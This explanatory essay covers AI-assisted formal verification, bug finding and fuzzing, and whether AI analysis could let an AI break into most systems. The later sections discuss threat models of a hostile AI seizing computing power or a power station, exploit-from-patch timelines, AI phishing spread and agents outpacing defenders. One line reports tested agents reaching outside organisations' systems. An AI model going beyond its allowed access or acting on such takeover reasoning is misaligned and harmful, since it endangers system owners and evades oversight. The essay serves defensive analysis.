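In CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, part of the task is to write the specification from an English description. When it appeared in 2025, the best system completed one of its 161 problems from start to finish. According to an automatic summary on the site ScienceToStartup, a later paper found that Claude Code had high success rates on both the specifications and the complete task. The problems are short exercises with clear descriptions, so a high score is weak evidence that a system could specify a company's invoicing rules.

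People still guide most of the larger projects. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an early version of Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but needed a human "project manager". The xv6 researchers played a similar role.

### Fault detectors and fuzzers

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the results of an Anthropic study that compared four methods of finding logic errors, all using the model Claude Mythos 5, on 21 old bugs from four open-source projects. The model had to infer the rule that the program broke in "blind" trials, while the researchers supplied the rule in "informed" trials.

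| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| Model writes an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Model directs symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Model assists a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

Supplying the rule raised the number of bugs found with informal proofs from 8 to all 21, with the same model and code. This fits Heelan's argument that a well-posed question can matter more than computing power.

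The scores partly reflect the models' memory of the bugs. When asked about the bugs without being shown any code, Opus 5 and later models each recalled between eight and ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. In blind code review, Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the comparison, found five of those nine and ten of the other 12.

Running the program is still the best way to confirm a suspected error, but a sanitizer detects only memory errors. For logic errors, Anthropic ran each input on the original and repaired versions of the program and counted the bug as found if the results differed. This method doesn't work for unknown bugs because it requires a repaired version.

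Sometimes a second program can take its place. In the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, together with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters then ran more than 1.7 million random programs and agreed on 99.95% of them. The remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases. Such a test can expose errors in the specification that the proof can't detect.

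Fuzzing did very badly in the comparison, but the test put it at a disadvantage because these bugs produced wrong answers instead of crashes. Projects such as SQLite had also been through years of fuzzing, which had presumably removed most of the bugs that fuzzers find easily. Fuzzers can also miss memory errors. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem.

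A fuzzer's main advantage is that it can run all day on every new version of a program for the price of electricity, so a project that already has harnesses has little reason to stop using one. But the evidence doesn't support relying on fuzzing to find logic flaws, even with a language model's help. The harnesses may turn out to be more valuable than the fuzzing, since the Anthropic and Theorem project took its specifications from them.

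### Analysers and solvers

Static analysers can accept or reject code automatically, a job that suits agents badly. For example, Linux lets users load small programs, written in a format called eBPF, into the kernel. Before such a program runs, a static analyser inside the kernel, called the eBPF verifier, rejects it unless the analysis shows that it is safe. An agent can't do this job because the answer has to come quickly and be the same every time.

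A verifier is itself a program and can contain flaws. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler, both of which reject programs they classify as unsafe. Auditing an analyser is a good use of an agent because one audit benefits every program the analyser later checks. Agents can also supply information that ordinary analysers lack, such as lists of function names like the one that helped CodeQL find memory leaks.

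SMT solvers are most useful for checking proposed answers. They tested both guesses about the copying loop, and they do the same kind of checking for Dafny and Verus. Symbolic execution added little to the search for bugs in Anthropic's comparison, since the model found the 13 bugs by reading the source code and the symbolic execution engine could confirm only two of them.

A language model can also write the properties that a model checker tests. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate requirements from English into properties for the model checker ESBMC. On nine control systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, the combination reached 46.5% accuracy, about the same as a NASA tool, with fewer false alarms. Newer models would very likely do better. A wrong translation is hard to notice,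 though, because the checker still gives a correct result for the mistranslated property.

### Memory-safe languages

In a memory-safe language, the compiler and run-time checks prevent a class of memory errors. If a programmer rewrote `put` in ordinary Rust and kept the faulty comparison, a call with key 7041 and position 16 would stop the program instead of changing the byte after the table. An attacker could still crash the service, but couldn't corrupt its memory this way. This protection needs neither a specification from the owner nor an agent, and it also covers flaws nobody has found.

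Rust lets programmers use operations the compiler can't check, but only in code marked `unsafe`. According to Lean (2026), unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. The reasons it should be safe usually appear only in comments. Engineers at Google are building a tool that lets developers write these reasons as Lean specifications next to the code, so that an agent can try to prove them. Most Rust code is not marked unsafe, so this focuses proof effort where it is most useful.

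Rust does not prevent logic errors. Eight of the 21 bugs in Anthropic's comparison came from image-png, a library written in Rust. A typing error in the key would be as harmful in Rust as in C, and the proxy and file server would still leak `secret.txt`. Since most of the flaws NOVA reported were not memory errors, rewriting old C code in Rust would remove some of the worst flaws but leave many others.

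### Proof assistants

Proof is the only general way for a defender to establish that no flaw of a stated kind remains. It can also reveal bugs that agents overlook when they read code. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, verified the parts of its software that it considered riskiest. One proof about C++ code exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. The company is describing its own work, but the result is plausible because a proof has to cover every case, including those a reviewer might skip because they look safe.

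The same company also had a failure. It proved that the design of a feature called reserve balance was correct, but the C++ code then diverged from the design, so the proof did not apply to the program that was running.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and outside researchers, has the same weakness. It produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The system exists as a paper, a protocol with proofs in Lean, and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that all three match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. To narrow the gap, the researchers wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the theorem covers, and compared it with the fast C++ version. The two agreed on every test,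 which connects the fast code to the proved code within the usual limits of testing.

A compiler error can also make a proof about source code fail to hold for the compiled program. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats such errors as a threat to guarantees about programs. In its experiment, an agent tried to write valid Rust programs that would be broken by known errors in LLVM, a framework that many compilers use. It spent up to four hours on each error. Proofs about machine code, like those for xv6 and the 123 libraries, avoid this problem.

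A theorem can also be true of the right program and still prove too little. The blog kirancodes discusses lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems says, in simplified form, that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this equation, although they compress nothing. The equation also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, and an attacker would send some other file. This theorem is useful for catching lost data, and lean-zip has others. But a user who knows only that the program "is verified" doesn't know which attacks the proof rules out.

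Finally, the checker itself may be wrong. In summer 2026, according to Mereja, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An AI that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted may find such a bug by accident. The usual defence is to check the proof again with a kernel written by different people in a different language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This second check matters more as proofs get longer. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could check by reading.

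### When the code changes

Proofs also need maintenance, even if the program stays the same. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a small library for moving data in memory, which he proved correct seven years earlier. He never changed the code, but a newer version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. He estimated that the repair would take several days and put it off for years before giving it to an agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools. He says the task suited an agent because the code already contained much of the reasoning behind the proof.

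People on other projects report that routine repairs are now fairly easy. A programmer on Microsoft's encryption library SymCrypt, quoted by Lean, says his team verifies code faster than they can write it. Ilya Sergey verified part of the smart-contract language Move in 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude handled proof repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed a person.

Proofs about machine code break more easily, because a new version of the compiler can change the instructions even if the source stays the same. An agent may be able to repair such a proof in hours, but an urgent security fix may be needed sooner. Users would then have to choose between a new version without a proof and an old version whose proof is valid but doesn't cover the flaw.

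## Whether such analysis would let an AI break into most systems

Even an attacker who understands a program perfectly needs a copy of it or access to a running system, a way to deliver the malicious input, enough computation, time before somebody fixes the flaw, and a target worth the trouble. These needs count against the last premise of the argument for global causal analysis, which is that an AI able to follow interactions across whole systems could break into systems that now resist attack. AI has eased some of these needs much more than others.

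### What an attacker needs besides a flaw

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on open-source software because flaws are easier to find in source code. In April 2026, he predicted that AI would soon find flaws in commercial products without their source code. Anthropic reported that month that Mythos Preview could already work out exploits for such products.

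AI helps attackers much less with software they can't obtain, such as a bank's in-house payment system. Schneier expects this kind of software to become more common, as people ask an AI to write a program for a single task and delete the program afterward. Such programs have many flaws today, but outsiders seldom get a copy to study.

The attacker also has to reach the flaw. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) calls a flaw a hazard, which becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. For example, SC Media's *7 vulnerabilities found in widely used FatFs library* describes seven flaws that researchers found with AI-powered fuzzing in FatFs, a file-system library inside security cameras, drones and industrial controllers. An attacker who knows all seven still has to get malicious input into the device on a USB drive or memory card, or in an update file.

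Many suspected flaws never become working attacks. Finite State (2026), a company that sells product-security tools, used language models to examine the built-in software of routers, vehicles and industrial controllers. Initial sorting left 802 suspected flaws that might let an attacker inject commands or code remotely. The researchers could demonstrate only 68. Some of the other 734 may be real, since such devices are hard to simulate, but an attacker would face the same difficulty.

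Attackers have used even fewer. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counts 2,203 flaws in industrial equipment that received a high or critical rating in 2024 and 2025. Only 29, or 1.3%, appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue leaves out attacks nobody noticed, and it reflects a time when writing an exploit took an expert. In Forescout's 2025 tests, 93% of AI models failed to develop an exploit, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that half of the models the firm tested in 2026 could produce a working one on their own. An open model did all the basic test tasks for less than $0.70.

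Industrial controllers are still harder to exploit. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes an experiment in which Forescout used AI to adapt existing exploits to such controllers. The adaptation worked, but it took a lot of help from researchers and more than $500 in model use. TechRadar considers this impractical for criminals but not for governments.

Lower costs also change which targets are worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a small firm brings in $1,000 on average. If the attack takes $5,000 of an expert's time, it isn't worth making, and the firm is safe even if its software is terrible. If an agent can do it for $50, the firm needs real defences. Something like this may be happening in industry. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is* (2026) covers a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.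 The share of respondents who named internet-reachable devices as an attacker's way in rose from 33% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, concludes that obscurity no longer protects them. But the ways in were mostly the same as the year before, so the survey is stronger evidence that attackers are working faster and at larger scale than that they are finding new kinds of flaw.

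In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing also reached real systems belonging to outside organisations.

### How long a flaw stays usable

A newly found flaw is most useful to an attacker before anyone fixes it. Someone must report it, the vendor must confirm it and write a patch, and customers must install the patch. ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* says that confirming a flaw and giving it a public identifier can take around three months. Help Net Security reports Unit 42's estimate that installing the patch then takes 55 days on average.

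A security patch helps attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of the software shows which lines changed. If working backwards from those lines to an exploit takes 30 days, a customer who installs the patch 55 days after its release is exposed for 25 days. An AI that could do this work in one day would increase that exposure to 54 days.

ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them* describes a case that fits this pattern. Lantronix released a patch for a flaw in its devices, which connect older serial equipment to networks. An attacker then exploited the flaw on one of Forescout's decoy devices, two weeks before Forescout published the details. Forescout thinks the attacker may have worked backwards from the patch. It is unknown whether the attacker used AI.

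The number of flaws to fix is also growing quickly. Forescout (2026) counts 37,137 newly published vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, 51% more than a year earlier. The developers of the database PostgreSQL postponed a release from 29 October to 19 November because it had 86% more bug fixes than the previous version, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. Vendors also have to filter out false reports that people generate with AI.

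Schneier thinks the outcome depends partly on whether AI can speed up patching as much as it speeds up finding flaws. He is less confident about patching, because it takes more testing and a broader understanding of the system. Large organisations often wait before installing a patch because they fear it will break something else. Global causal analysis would greatly help defenders here, since it could predict what a patch would break. If it cut the average delay from 55 days to five, an attacker who needed one day to build an exploit would have four days to use it.

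### Devices that nobody patches

Some devices never get a fix. Forescout's study of network software included a wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business. Help Net Security reports that the AI system found seven flaws specific to that device, including an administrator password that the owner can't change. FatFs's maintainer did not respond to requests for fixes, so each manufacturer has to repair its own copy.

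Help Net Security's *The devices winning the race to get hacked in 2026* (2026) reports Forescout's finding that the share of legacy Windows systems was 39% in retail, 35% in healthcare and 29% in financial services. These shares had grown since Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Routers and switches averaged 32 vulnerabilities each.

This is strong evidence that an AI could break into a great many systems. But it does little to support the argument about global causal analysis, because an attacker can enter an unpatched router through a flaw that is already public. More intelligence helps mainly by making it easier to find the router and try the exploit.

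Forescout advises owners to isolate devices they can't patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Isolation is often imperfect. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named removable media, such as the USB drives and laptops that carry updates into isolated plants, as a way for attackers to get in. Companies are also adding new connections. Of the AI systems that respondents had installed in their operations, 26% could send data or commands to the machinery's control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%.

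An attacker who breaks into a control system can't necessarily cause a disaster. Hoffman recommends rejecting any setting outside the equipment's limits and restricting how fast settings can change. A boiler controller that refuses temperatures above a safe maximum will refuse them whether the order comes from an operator, a faulty AI or an intruder. The intruder would have to defeat this check as well, which is much harder if the check runs on separate hardware.

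### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Aitel and Geer think the most important unknown is whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw from a program that has six makes it noticeably safer, but if the program has 6,000, removing one makes almost no difference and the money would be better spent on something else.

The number of flaws in a program determines how much a defender gains by searching with the same tools as an attacker. Suppose each of them finds 50 flaws at random, and the defender fixes all 50 of theirs. If the program has 60 flaws, the defender will have fixed about 42 of the flaws the attacker found, leaving eight. If it has 6,000, the defender will probably have fixed at most one. Eight flaws are still plenty for an attacker, but a defender who keeps searching can hope to find all 60, which isn't realistic with 6,000.

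Real searches aren't random, and similar models probably find many of the same easy flaws, which helps whoever searches first. But the small overlap between NOVA's findings and public records suggests that flaws may be dense.

ITPro reports that one researcher and an intern at Microsoft spent three months using an AI system on parts of the Linux kernel and reported 59 bugs. The bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were more than 20 years old. Years of human review had therefore missed many flaws, but the number that remain can't be inferred from this. Searching the same code again would be more informative. If the second search found far fewer bugs, that would suggest either that few were left or that the tool had already found all it could.

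Aitel and Geer add that the question may stop mattering if tools can remove whole classes of flaw at once. A memory-safe language does this for most memory errors, however many there are.

### An estimate from two searches

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate the number of flaws in software. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Forescout's AI system searched ten network stacks and confirmed 99 flaws, and the researchers had a list of 82 known flaws for comparison.

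| | Already known | Not known before |
|---|---|---|
| AI system found it | 33 | 66 |
| AI system missed it | 49 | Unknown |

The method requires both searches to cover the same software, and it isn't clear that they did. Forescout's report on its earlier research, *Project Memoria*, lists 97 flaws in 14 stacks. Only seven of the ten stacks in the new study had been part of earlier work, and Help Net Security doesn't say which stacks the 82 known flaws came from.

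Suppose first that the 82 do cover all ten. The AI system found 33 of them, or about 40%. If it finds unknown flaws at the same rate, its 99 finds are about 40% of the total, which gives

99 × 82 / 33 = 246

The two searches together found 148 different flaws (33 + 66 + 49), so about 98 would remain unfound. This is a rough calculation from the published counts, not a Forescout finding.

If the 82 previously known flaws come only from the seven stacks studied before, the estimate must exclude whatever the AI system found in the other three. Suppose half of its 66 new flaws were in those three. It then found 66 flaws in the seven stacks, 33 new and 33 previously known, and the estimated total for those stacks is 66 × 82 / 33 = 164. Of these, 115 are now known and 49 remain to be found. This method gives no estimate for the other three stacks.

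The calculation also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. For example, a program might have 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and two independent searches might each find 60% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each search would find 70 flaws, and on average 37 of these would be found by both. The formula would then give a total of 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132, when the true number is 200. The estimate is too low because both searches find mostly easy flaws, which increases the overlap between them.

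Forescout's scanning rules also make the estimate too low. The researchers based them partly on flaws from earlier investigations, so the system was more likely to rediscover those flaws than to find unfamiliar ones. The estimate could instead be too high if the AI and the earlier researchers were good at finding different kinds of flaw, because their findings would then overlap less than those of two similar searches. Given both problems and the doubt about coverage, 98 shouldn't be treated as a count of the flaws that remain.

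Still, a total in the low hundreds for ten stacks would average only a few dozen per stack. A well-funded team could work through that many, so these small, specialised programs may be closer to Aitel and Geer's sparse case than to their dense one. Large web applications may be quite different.

### Whether the balance would shift

Some computer scientists who doubt that people would lose control of AI expect attackers and defenders to continue much as they do now. Both sides would use AI to look for unknown flaws, attackers to exploit them and defenders to fix them, and neither would necessarily gain an advantage. These scientists argue that a hostile AI should be compared with people who have powerful AI tools of their own and could also use them to verify much more software.

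Critics reply that a hostile AI may not need to beat people at long-term strategy if it can break into enough computers quickly. The computer scientists expect AI to be strongest at short, well-defined tasks, and hacking is one of these. But defenders' AI tools would be strong at them too, so the disagreement is largely about whether defenders would use their tools in time and on enough systems. Microsoft can search Windows for flaws before attackers find them, but a volunteer who maintains a small software library used by thousands of companies may lack both the money and the time to do the same.

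Schneier thinks defenders will have the advantage with new software, because developers can have an AI find and fix flaws before release. He thinks attackers will have it with old software if defenders can find flaws but can't reliably patch them. He expects the software in internet-connected devices to be especially vulnerable, since it tends to be of lower quality and often has no security team.

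In a 2022 forum discussion, someone with a doctorate in computer science asked how much the risk from AI would fall if people could make important software almost free of vulnerabilities. A respondent who had worked in security for about 25 years thought it wouldn't fall much unless security was very close to perfect, because an AI with internet access would attack whatever was left unsecured. Nearly everything would therefore have to be secure before such an AI appeared.

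How convincing this is depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to get computing power, any million computers will do, so the AI could still use the unsecured half if half the world's machines were secured. If the goal is to control a particular power station, vulnerable computers elsewhere help only if there is a route from them to the station. Securing the station and everything connected to it could then make a big difference, even if most of the world's cameras and routers stayed vulnerable.

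The questioner objected that modern systems have several layers of defence, so taking over one program no longer means taking over the whole machine. If three barriers each stop nine attacks in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. But the respondent pointed out that many barriers on a machine rely on the same few mechanisms. If all three depend on the operating-system kernel, a single kernel flaw may defeat them all. The attacker also may not need the whole machine, since taking over the database program is enough to get the contents of a database.

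Other layers work by slowing attackers down. If each barrier takes a human attacker a week, and defenders usually notice an intruder within ten days, two barriers are enough. Ten days is too slow against an agent like GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically got through AISI's hardest simulated network in less than a day. Defenders would have to respond within hours, probably automatically. The respondent was sceptical of automatic responses, which attackers can sometimes exploit. In the SANS survey, only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

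Speed doesn't help an attacker get past a barrier that a proof covers, so long as the real machine behaves like the proof's model. If a small verified kernel separates two programs, an attacker can try a million times a second and still fail. This is a good reason to prove a few critical boundaries secure. The respondent also worried that buyers can seldom tell secure products from those that merely claim to be secure, so companies that spend more on security may go out of business first. Proofs alone don't solve this problem, though a published proof would help buyers who can read its specification.

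### Attacks that need no new flaw

Another view is that AI does more lasting harm by turning new patches into exploits, and by making better use of each computer after breaking into it, than by finding unknown flaws. Researchers have regularly found serious unknown flaws for more than 20 years, and large software makers could probably cope with ten or even a hundred times as many for a limited period.

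For example, a software engineer's laptop may hold passwords, private messages, and permission to change code that other people install. A human criminal with thousands of stolen laptops has no time to study each one, but an agent could read everything on all of them and write convincing messages to the owners' colleagues. If every victim led to two new ones, the total would reach 2,047 ten rounds after the first. In practice the spread would be slower, because some victims would overlap and some companies would notice.

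AI agents are already good at phishing, which is one way to break into systems. In an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, with 101 participants in four groups, 12% of those who received ordinary phishing emails clicked the link. Emails written by human experts and emails written by an AI without help each had a click rate of 54%. The groups were small, but the difference is large.

Patches and proofs about a program don't remove this danger, because a correctly working program still accepts commands from someone with a valid password. Schneier expects attackers to turn to users, and to actions that a system permits but its designers didn't foresee, as ordinary flaws become harder to find. An organisation can limit the damage by restricting what one person's account can do alone, for example by requiring a second engineer to approve any change to shared code. Attack graphs like MulVAL's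 could show which accounts lead to which systems if they included employees as well as machines. Analysis of a whole organisation could therefore help an attacker who has found no new flaw in its software, and it could show defenders which permissions to remove.
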